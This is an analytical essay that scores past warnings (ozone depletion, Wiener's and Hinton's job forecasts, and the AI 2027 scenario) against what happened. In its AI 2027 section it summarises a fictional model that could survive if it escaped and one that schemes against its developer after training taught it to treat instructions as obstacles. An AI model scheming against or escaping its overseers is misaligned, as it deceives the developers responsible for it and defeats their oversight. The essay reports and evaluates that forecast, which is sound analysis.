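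More seriously, the simulation assumes, as *The Limits to Growth* did, that nobody reacts to the damage. If the Montreal talks had failed, some governments would probably have banned CFCs as the hole grew, and more would have followed when ozone thinned over their own cities. The simulation therefore estimates the harm from never responding, which is larger than the harm the treaty averted. A better comparison would assume that the treaty came ten or twenty years later. Even a short delay would have been harmful, though, because the additional gases would have stayed in the air for decades.

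A more modest estimate needs fewer assumptions because it uses a chemical level that actually occurred. In NOAA (2026), an announcement of that year's measurements, Paul Newman said that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting substances were still at their 2000 peak. The hole covered 10.5 million square miles at its largest, so it would have been roughly 10 to 20% larger. This estimate covers only the benefit since 2000 and leaves out the growth that the treaty prevented before then.

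### Slow recovery

Recovery is hard to see from one year to the next, and a single year can make the treaty look like a success or a failure. WMO (2026), a bulletin from the World Meteorological Organization, ranked the 2025 ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. Its ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tons, against an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. But the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, according to NOAA, because weak weather disturbances left the polar vortex unusually large.

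The trend in chlorine is more informative because it depends much less on the weather. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen about a third of the way from their peak around 2000 to their level before the hole appeared. The United Nations' 2022 assessment projected that, if policies stay in place, ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next assessment's full report, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of 2026. In November, ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) put the hole's expected recovery in the 2070s.

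Some emissions continue legally. The protocol exempts CFCs and related chemicals that factories use up as raw materials for other products, on the assumption that only 0.5% escapes. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) argues that these emissions are slowing the ozone layer's recovery.

The effect on health is harder to measure than the effect on ozone. *Camada de ozônio está se recuperando* (2026), a Portuguese-language report on the WMO's findings, says yearly UV doses in parts of Europe have risen by up to 20% since 1995, but attributes 80% of the increase to reduced cloud cover. Sunbathing habits and better diagnosis also affect how many skin cancers doctors record, so cancer statistics alone cannot show how many cases ozone loss has caused.

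### Why the causal claim survived the wrong numbers

The claim that CFCs destroy ozone depended on three steps that scientists could check separately. The gases last long enough to reach the stratosphere, UV radiation breaks them apart and releases chlorine, and the chlorine destroys ozone without being used up. Laboratory and balloon measurements supported each step within a few years.

The size of the loss depended on the share of the chlorine in an active form at any moment, which was much harder to know. Dozens of other reactions affect that share. When chemists corrected one, the estimated loss could double or halve, but more chlorine still meant less ozone. According to WMO's *Model Predictions*, a chapter of the 1985 international assessment, CFCs remained the principal threat to ozone through more than a decade of modelling, which also covered high-flying aircraft and fertilisers.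 The forecasts also depended on assumptions about future emissions. As with climate models, a fair score has to separate those assumptions from the chemistry.

A correction that changes only the size of the effect is therefore weak evidence against a warning. A measurement that disproved an essential step in the argument, for instance by showing that soil absorbs CFCs within a year, would have been strong evidence against the CFC warning.

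The cloud chemistry missing from the ozone models made the ozone loss much worse, whereas the price changes and substitution missing from World3, the model used in *The Limits to Growth*, made shortages less likely. Showing that a model is incomplete therefore shows that its forecast is unreliable, but not that the danger is smaller.

### Scoring the 1974 warning

"Capability" here means that ordinary consumer products could alter the stratosphere. The marks cover the 1974 paper and Rowland and Molina's later forecast and call for a ban.

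| Part | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Right | CFCs from spray cans and refrigerators reached the stratosphere and released chlorine there |
| Date | Open | The forecast of a 7 to 13% loss in 100 years assumed rising CFC levels, and governments stopped the rise |
| Mechanism | Partly right | Chlorine from CFCs destroyed the ozone, but the worst losses needed reactions on cloud particles |
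| Consequence | Right | Ozone fell worldwide, and by far more over Antarctica |
| Remedy | Right | Chlorine in the stratosphere began to fall after governments restricted the gases |

The mark for the consequence applies to the loss of ozone, not to the number of additional skin cancers, which remains unsettled because governments acted before the loss over populated regions became large. The mark for the remedy depends on a comparison with earlier years, because the whole world shares one stratosphere and no region was unaffected by the cuts in CFC use.

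## Machines and jobs: from Norbert Wiener to the radiologists

Chemists could test each step of the ozone warning in a laboratory or with a balloon. Whether machines will put people out of work depends partly on how employers, customers and governments respond, which is much harder to test in advance. Norbert Wiener warned in 1949 that automatic factories would cause mass unemployment. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that software would soon read medical scans better than radiologists, the doctors who specialise in interpreting them. Both men knew far more about the machines than about the jobs. Their warnings that people could lose control over machines are a separate argument.

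### Wiener's letter to the car workers' union

Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In August 1949 he wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers, because a large company had asked him for advice on automatic controls. *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (Wiener, 1949) describes the machine he would have recommended. A small, cheap, fast computer would use readings from thermometers and photoelectric cells to operate the factory's equipment. Sensors would report each movement back to the computer so it could correct its own errors. Engineers could adapt the same machine to many industries by changing its program.

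Wiener thought this would "undoubtedly lead to the factory without employees", such as an automatic car assembly line. He guessed that unemployment would become critical in ten to twenty years, or within two if a war took large numbers of workers out of the factories. He turned the company down but expected others to have the same idea. He therefore suggested that the union either build the machines itself and keep the profits for workers or try to suppress the idea, and he offered to support either course.

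Wiener set out the structural argument in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). An automatic machine, he wrote, is the economic equivalent of a slave, and anyone who competes with slaves must accept the conditions of slaves. He expected factory owners to install the machines wherever they saw a quick profit and leave the public to deal with the damage. He warned that the resulting unemployment would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke". Machines would take over routine office work as well as factory work, but he thought that corner shops and garages were safe, and that varied crops and weather gave farm workers some protection.

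In the second edition (1954), Wiener kept the forecast but said he had become less pessimistic after meeting managers who took the problem seriously. He also admitted that the dates were largely a matter of economics, "on which I am not an expert".

### What happened to employment

These American figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1946 to date*.

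| Year | People employed | Share of people aged 16 and over with a job | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 57.7 million | 55.4% | 5.9% |
| 1964 | 69.3 million | 55.7% | 5.2% |
| 1969 | 77.9 million | 58.0% | 3.5% |
| 1975 | 85.8 million | 56.1% | 8.5% |
| 1982 | 99.5 million | 57.8% | 9.7% |
| 2016 | 151.4 million | 59.7% | 4.9% |

When Wiener's twenty years ended in 1969, unemployment was lower than when he wrote to Reuther. The highest annual rate between 1946 and 2016 was 9.7%, in 1982, less than half the 20.1% that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1935 to date* gives for 1935. The Korean War began ten months after the letter and did not bring on the crisis early, as unemployment fell to 2.9% by 1953. But the war is only a weak test, because Wiener had a much larger mobilisation in mind.

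According to *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, more than a million factory workers, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union, lost their jobs to automation in a first wave that began in the 1960s. The post adds that automation seems to have had much less effect on overall unemployment.

One explanation for Wiener's error is that the technology came later than he expected. *AI panics*, a 2016 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, argues that he seriously underestimated how hard it would be for machines to recognise patterns and control complex robots. A reader replied that Wiener was not far off, since General Motors put its first robot on an assembly line in 1961. A commenter on *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* defends his economics, saying that machines as capable as an average person and cheaper than the minimum wage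 would certainly cause great unemployment.

The late arrival of technology cannot be the whole explanation, because farm machinery came quickly. Between 1947 and 1964, output per farm worker rose by 5.7% a year while farm output rose by only 1.4% a year, and the number of people working on farms fell from 8.2 million to 4.8 million. Wiener had thought farming partly protected, but its employment fell faster than anything seen in the car factories. Total employment in the country kept rising, although many of the people who left farming did badly in the cities.

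### The Triple Revolution and the commission of 1966

By 1964 unemployment had been above 5% for more than six years, and many people blamed computers. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), whose members included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, published a memorandum on what it called "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. (The other two revolutions were in weapons and human rights.) The committee argued that cybernation could produce almost unlimited goods with less and less labour, but that most people could buy those goods only if they had a job, so a growing class of jobless people would live in poverty. It wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right.

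The committee refused to predict an exact pace, but it offered evidence. Output per hour had grown by more than 3.5% a year since 1960, faster than before. Private industry had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs between 1957 and 1962 through its own efforts. The committee also thought that the official count of 4 million unemployed left out at least 4 million more people who had given up looking for work.

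The same year, Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, as The New York Review of Books put it, "to exorcise the specter of technological unemployment". Its members included Reuther and the economist Robert Solow. The commission's report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), summed up its position as "technology eliminates jobs, not work" and rejected the view that paid work was becoming obsolete.

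The commission's explanation was partly arithmetic. If each worker produces more and more people want jobs, the country has to sell more goods and services just to keep unemployment steady. The growth it needs is roughly

growth in output per hour + growth in the labour force − the yearly fall in working hours.

Between 1953 and 1960 the economy grew by 2.4% a year. The commission calculated that another 0.4 percentage points of growth a year would have stopped unemployment from rising. On this account, the problem was weak spending, and the government could fix it by cutting taxes or spending more.

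Congress's 1964 tax cut helped to test the two explanations. If machines had made the least educated workers unemployable, extra spending should have done little for them. But in 1965 unemployment fell from 7.6% to 5.9% among people with eight years of schooling or less, and only from 1.5% to 1.4% among college graduates. Spending on the Vietnam War also helped, but it too worked by raising demand. The table above partly answers the point about hidden unemployment. People who have given up looking for work do not count as unemployed, but they do lower the share of people with a job, and that share rose. The rise came largely from more women taking jobs, which can hide a decline among men.

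The commission also forecast that 88.7 million people would have jobs in 1975 if the government kept demand growing. A recession held employment to 85.8 million that year, but it reached 88.8 million in 1976. The commission had mostly extended existing trends, and its forecast was much closer than those that predicted a sharp break.

The two sides agreed on more than this suggests. The commission also recommended a minimum income for families and government jobs for people who could find no other work. Reuther and four other members signed the report but complained that it lacked urgency. They had some reason to, because rising national employment does little for a miner in a town whose only pit has closed, and coal mining had lost 46% of its jobs in seven years.

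### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

Hinton is a pioneer of deep learning, in which software learns from large numbers of examples. At a conference in Toronto in 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists. According to The New Republic, he called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten but that "we've got plenty of radiologists already". The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage objected. Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The prediction itself has two parts, so Hinton made three claims in all:

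- Software would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.
- Radiologists would therefore lose their profession. Hinton compared them to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down.
- Hospitals and medical schools should stop training new ones at once.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that Hinton has since said he was speaking only about image analysis. But his coyote comparison and his advice make sense only if better image analysis puts radiologists out of work, so all three claims need checking.

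### How well the software reads scans

The first claim seemed to come true almost immediately. In 2017 researchers released CheXNet, a program that was trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays and detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By 2025, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, about three-quarters of the medical AI devices it had cleared.

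That number is weak evidence of superhuman accuracy. Most of the models assist a doctor, and to get clearance, a maker only has to show that its model matches a tool already on the market. Most also look for a single problem in one type of scan, such as a broken rib on a chest CT, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. About 60% of the models deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which together account for a minority of scans.

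Test results also tend to overstate how well a model will work elsewhere. Works in Progress reports that accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals, which may use different equipment or record their data differently. Of the models cleared in 2024 whose makers gave the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital. Developers also tend to leave out blurred or ambiguous images, which doctors find hardest. One radiologist described a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

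Even accurate software can make doctors worse at diagnosis. In a 2004 trial, breast-screening specialists who used an early computer aid found barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without it found 68%. Many seem to have relaxed when the computer flagged nothing. A larger study of 430,000 mammograms found that clinics with such software carried out 20% more biopsies but detected no more cancer. These programs were much cruder than deep learning, so the results are better evidence about doctors than about current AI.

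Hinton's forecast therefore came true on narrow tests, and sooner than he expected. The evidence doesn't show that software reads the whole range of scans better than radiologists in ordinary hospitals. But much of that evidence is older than the newest general-purpose models, which could handle many types of scan at once.

### More radiologists, more vacancies and higher pay

Hinton's longer deadline of ten years runs out in 2026. Over that period the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10%, according to an economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed. In May 2026 a recruiting firm counted 7,469 open posts, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. The Mayo Clinic increased its radiology staff by 55%, to 400, according to *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* in Radiology Business.

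Surveys differ on radiologists' pay. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives an average of $571,000 for 2025, and Works in Progress gives $520,000, which is 48% more than in 2015. American consumer prices rose by roughly 36% over the same decade, so most of that increase was inflation. But pay should have fallen if the profession were dying out, and the vacancies suggest that hospitals want more radiologists than they can find.

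The advice to stop training radiologists was the most dangerous of the three claims, because its effects would have been slow to reverse. Training takes five or six years after medical school, so a halt in 2016 would have begun to reduce the supply in about 2021. American programmes now offer about 1,200 places a year. A hospital that trains too many radiologists can retrain them, but one that stops too early has to wait years for replacements. Hinton's advice also assumed that there were already enough radiologists, which a computer scientist had no special knowledge of. No country followed it, but the young doctor who wrote the New Republic article knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

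### Elastic demand, and the difference between a task and a job

Hinton now accepts that he was wrong. According to a summary by CEOInterviews, a site that collects interviews, he gives two reasons: demand for healthcare is elastic, meaning that people use a lot more of it when it becomes cheaper or quicker, and he did not fully understand what radiologists do.

Suppose that AI cuts the time needed to read a scan by 30%, and that cheaper, faster scans lead doctors to order 50% more of them. Total reading hours become

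0.70 × 1.50 = 1.05

times what they were, so radiologists spend 5% more time reading. The break-even point is a 43% rise in scans, since 1 ÷ 0.70 = 1.43.

Something like this happened when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. Works in Progress cites a Vancouver hospital where, within a year, radiologists became 27% more productive with X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans, and none lost their jobs. Across the United States, scans per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. With Vancouver's productivity gains, 60% more scans would have meant more hours on X-rays but about a fifth fewer on CT, unless CT use grew faster than the average. So elastic demand protects jobs only while demand grows faster than productivity. Not all of the recent growth comes from cheaper scans. Americans have been getting older and more of them have health insurance, which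 would have kept radiologists busy even without AI.

The second reason is that interpreting images is only one task in a radiologist's job. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36% of their time on it. They spent the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and performing procedures. If software did all the interpreting and the other work grew in step with the number of scans, each scan would still take 64% as much of a radiologist's time as before. A 56% rise in scans would then keep every radiologist employed.

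But a reader of Works in Progress objected that the study counted time spent on meals, as well as teaching and hands-on procedures, which many radiologists do little or none of. If reading scans takes up 70% of a typical radiologist's working time, the number of scans would have to more than triple to keep everyone employed once reading was fully automated. Hinton's mistake about the job therefore matters less for radiologists who do little except read scans.

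### What would make the forecast come true late

Hinton has also defended the forecast as right in direction but too early. He told the New York Times, according to The Decoder, that he had overestimated the speed of change. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that he put his error at about a factor of three. That would turn five years into fifteen, moving the deadline to 2031, and ten years into thirty.

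This defence does not fit well with his other two. If he was only too early, radiologists should start to lose work around 2031. If he mistook a task for a job, they might keep their jobs even after software reads scans better than they do. For radiologists to become largely unnecessary, several things would have to change:

- Software would have to read nearly every type of scan reliably in hospitals where nobody had tested it before.
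- Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurers, would have to pay for scans that no doctor had read. They now require a licensed physician to do the final reading.
- Malpractice insurers would have to cover diagnoses by software alone. Many contracts now exclude them, because one faulty program could harm thousands of patients.
- The demand for scans would have to stop keeping up. If reading time fell by 90%, doctors would have to order ten times as many scans to keep reading hours constant, which seems very unlikely.
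- Other staff or machines would have to take over most of the remaining work.

Better AI could bring about the first of these changes and speed up the next two. So the past ten years are good evidence about software that saves radiologists some time, but much weaker evidence about software that could do nearly all the reading alone. Early signs of that would include regulators clearing software to report common scans without a doctor, followed by fewer vacancies and falling pay for newly qualified radiologists.

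### Entry-level office jobs

In 2025 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. He has since argued, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, that AI may also transform and expand some kinds of work. The deadline is 2030, so it is too early to judge the warning. It is also hard to score because he said "could" without giving a probability.

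Radiology is an imperfect guide to office work. An insurer or regulator seldom requires a licensed person to sign off a junior employee's spreadsheet, and some office jobs consist mostly of one task. Machines already make more than nine in ten decisions about which posts to remove from Facebook and Instagram. But accountants survived the arrival of spreadsheets by doing less arithmetic and giving more advice. Job losses may also be harder to see than layoffs, because a company can keep its experienced staff and hire fewer beginners. Company announcements are poor evidence that AI is replacing workers. Snap and Block have both given AI as a reason for layoffs, but a company may prefer that explanation to admitting that it hired too many people.

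Early studies have produced mixed results. In August 2025 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, using American payroll records, reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. There was no similar fall among older workers in the same occupations. Two months later, researchers at Yale University's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution found no clear disruption in the labour market as a whole.

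Both findings can be correct. If young people in exposed occupations make up 2% of all workers, a 13% fall removes about 0.3% of jobs, which is too little to stand out in national figures. The payroll study is therefore the more relevant test of Amodei's warning, but it cannot easily show that AI caused the fall. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back when interest rates rose, which also hurt beginners. If AI is the cause, the gap should keep growing, and it should appear in countries and industries that had no hiring boom.

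### Scoring the warnings about jobs

| Part | Wiener | Hinton |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Partly right: computers came to control much of industry, but few factories run without workers | Partly right: software beat radiologists on narrow tests but was less reliable in new hospitals |
| Date | Wrong: unemployment was lower after twenty years | Wrong: five years passed, and Hinton says he was too early by a factor of three |
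| Mechanism | Partly right: machines replaced many workers, but most people found other work | Wrong: reading scans is only part of the job, and demand for them grew |
| Consequence | Wrong: unemployment never came near the level of the 1930s | Wrong: there are more radiologists, and hospitals are short of them |
| Remedy | Open: the union neither built the machines nor suppressed them | Wrong: training continued, and the shortage shows that it was needed |

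The mark for Wiener's consequence needs defending, because governments did take a precaution when they cut taxes and raised spending. That worked because employers still wanted the people whom machines had displaced. Wiener's comparison with slave labour implied that employers would want them only on terms no free worker could accept. The Triple Revolution memorandum would get similar marks, except that it gave no date and no American government has tested its remedy, a guaranteed income for everyone. All the marks that apply to Amodei's warning are open.

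## AI 2027: a warning written as a dated scenario

Dario Amodei's warning about office jobs has a single deadline, whereas *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) gives a date for nearly every step. The scenario, which five writers published in April 2025, covers the following two and a half years, up to the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at the AI company OpenAI, and Eli Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The five writers said they aimed for predictive accuracy, and compared the task to predicting the course of a third world war.

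### The story, from mid-2025 to the end of 2027

The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which is a few months ahead of its rivals and focuses on AI that can help with AI research.

| Date | Events in the scenario | Speed of OpenBrain's research |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer, appear but are unreliable | |
| Early 2026 | AI begins to automate coding | 1.5 times normal |
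| Mid-2026 | China starts to nationalise its AI research | |
| Late 2026 | AI takes some jobs and upsets the market for junior programmers | |
| January 2027 | A model called Agent-2 might be able to survive on its own if it escaped | 3 times |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 | |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a "superhuman coder": as good as the best human programmers, but much faster and cheaper | 4 times |
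| June 2027 | Most of OpenBrain's human researchers can no longer contribute usefully | 10 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human and willing to scheme against the company | 50 times |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence | |

A speed of 1.5 means OpenBrain improves its algorithms, the methods for turning computing power into performance, as much in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power. Computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, so making algorithmic progress ten times as fast makes overall progress only about five times as fast.

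Agent-4 turns against OpenBrain because of how the company trained it. Training rewards success at tasks and rewards honesty only where graders can check it, so the model learns to treat its other instructions as obstacles. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending.

AI 2027's authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. They also knew that detail makes a story less probable. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said they had wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, because specific hypotheses are useful even when each one is unlikely.

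### How the authors arrived at March 2027

AI 2027 based its date for the superhuman coder largely on time horizon, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Length means the time a skilled person needs for the task, not the time the model takes. If a model succeeds at half of the software tasks that take skilled people an hour, its 50% time horizon is one hour.

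METR found that the length of software tasks AI could complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that. According to *AI 2027*, if the trend continued to speed up, by March 2027 AI could complete with 80% reliability software tasks that would take a person years.

That "if" matters a great deal. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in February 2025, at one hour. Two years later, the horizon would be:

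- 64 hours, or eight working days, if every doubling takes four months
- about 415 hours, or ten working weeks, if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before
- about 18,400 hours, or nine working years, if each takes 15% less.

After three doublings, the slowest and fastest of these curves are still less than two months apart, so it is hardly possible to distinguish them from early data. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) now accept this criticism in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They say people disagree about how far the trend will bend upwards, which can lead to vastly different predictions, and they call this a huge weakness of the method. They add that nobody knows what time horizon would amount to automating a programmer's job, or whether any finite one would.

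The forecasters disagreed from the start. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting group that helped with the timeline, thought superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the others expected. Because Lifland distrusted the model, his own median was 2030 rather than the model's December 2028.

For each later milestone, "AI 2027" estimates how long human researchers would need to reach it without AI, then divides that time by the expected speed-up from AI. If people alone would need ten years and AI makes the work 20 times as fast, the step takes six months. In the scenario's September 2027, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times as fast as people, but algorithms improve only 50 times as fast as normal because limited computing power makes the copies wait for experiments to run. "AI 2027" says the changes of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower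 than in the story.

### Where the time horizon stops being reliable

METR's estimates of the 50% horizon rose steeply, from three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By February 2026 the best public model had reached about 12 hours. A correction in March 2026 lowered some recent values by up to 20%. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview that spring and reported only "at least 16 hours", because it considers longer measurements unreliable with its current tasks. Adding longer tasks is expensive because skilled people must be paid to spend days or weeks on each one. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still reported both rapid progress and growing difficulty in measuring it.

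The horizon also depends on the kind of task. A benchmark needs tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed, and real work is often messier. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks there than METR's trend implies. He says OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* predicted. But Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports great success on large software tasks whose results are easy to check. The two findings are compatible, so how fast AI can automate AI research depends on how much of that research is easy to check, which METR's time horizon does not measure.

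### The authors' own grading

In early 2026 the authors' organisation marked its own predictions for the previous year, in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each number, it compared the actual speed of change with the predicted speed. In the scenario, for example, the leading company reaches a value of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI took six months to get there, so its value grew at about a third of the predicted pace. Other results varied widely:

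- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding, the authors expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
- OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the $18 billion they predicted.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the authors' model that produces a superhuman coder in March 2027. It grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.
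- AI sped up research less than predicted, mainly because the authors had overestimated its effect at the start.

Overall, they put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. They averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. A simple average would have given 75%, so this choice lowered their score, despite the temptation to be generous when grading their own predictions.

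The authors judged that most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule, such as companies using AI agents despite their unreliability. They admit that some of these predictions were easy because they were already true in April 2025. Their clearest error was to imagine OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind it, when the gap between the top American companies was two months at most. One reader replied that no company is clearly in the lead any more, because each is ahead in a different area.

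By July 2026 the authors thought 75% was closer to the truth, and in August they gave a range of 70 to 90%. Part of the improvement may come from a change in what they counted, because the August grading left out the old benchmark predictions, including the one about SWE-bench. The authors also recorded a clear miss in August, since as far as they could tell, China had not merged its AI projects by mid-2026.

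### What 75% of the pace does to a date

Superintelligence arrives in the scenario in December 2027, 32 months after publication. At 75% of the pace it would take

32 ÷ 0.75 = 42.7 months,

which moves it to about November 2028. The superhuman coder moves from March to November 2027, a delay of eight months instead of eleven, because later events have more time in which to fall behind. At 65% of the pace, superintelligence would arrive in about May 2029, and at 90% in the spring of 2028.

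This arithmetic assumes a constant pace, but the scenario depends on the pace changing. Because the AI Futures Project expected growth in computing power to slow, it projected that the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between mid-2028 and mid-2030, rather than between late 2027 and mid-2029. If AI speeds up its own development, the arithmetic instead gives dates that are too late, and a scenario running late in 2026 could catch up in 2027.

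### Forecasts that moved later, then earlier

The team's forecasts moved later during 2025. A July update to the model moved its median date for the superhuman coder later by a year and a half. In a reply to *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, an outside check posted on the forum LessWrong, a team member said the team's medians ranged from roughly 2028 to 2033.

In 2026 the dates moved earlier again. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. This milestone is slightly easier than the superhuman coder. A company has reached it when it would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In a post for the AI Futures Project, Lifland guessed that the biggest remaining difference between him and Kokotajlo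 was intuition. Kokotajlo felt that coding agents would get there in 2027 or 2028, and Lifland felt that they would take longer.

In August the team added a method that depends less on the shape of METR's curve. It uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that the excess over 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in about May 2028.

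This answers one criticism but makes the forecast more vulnerable to another, because the evidence on uplift is poor. In METR's randomised trial of early-2025 tools, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI. In a later study, METR found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 reported an average uplift of 4. If the true uplift in August 2026 was 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly the lowest possible value, the same calculation gives the spring of 2030. When asked about this in the comments on its grading, the AI Futures Project replied that it also wished it had better estimates.

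### Is AI speeding up AI research?

By September 2026 people were disputing whether the scenario's central feedback loop had started, and the public record was ambiguous. Anthropic reported that its model Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, but it used its own models to make the ratings. Naam argued that OpenAI's results on real research tasks were flat. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that anyone looking only at released models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress.

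METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with a rough guess of 80%. By that guess, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.

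This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development, but outsiders can't fully check it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said that publishing the details could give others a roadmap for going faster. METR's assessment also covers only one company and about one year. Employees who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. This is hard to reconcile with a doubling of progress unless they were exaggerating or something else, such as waiting for experiments, was slowing the research.

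Readers of the report drew different conclusions. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is met if progress reaches twice its earlier rate, or is expected to, plausibly because of AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

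The *AI 2027* team changed its forecasts more in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) than it had in the previous year and a half. On 10 November, the team calculated that the research speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario, although in August it had been one of the measures furthest behind. The forecasters now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. A company would then do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. Lifland's median had been about 2030. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

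The new dates warrant caution. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the authors' model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration this large by November. They got a new date by keeping only the runs that matched METR's estimate, in which the median arrival of the superhuman researcher was February 2027. But those runs are the model's most extreme, and a model that gave such low odds to the current situation is a doubtful guide to what comes next. The authors acknowledge that the model was wrong and have not settled why. Their simpler extrapolations mostly give dates from late 2027 to mid-2028. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting.

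### What would hold at another pace

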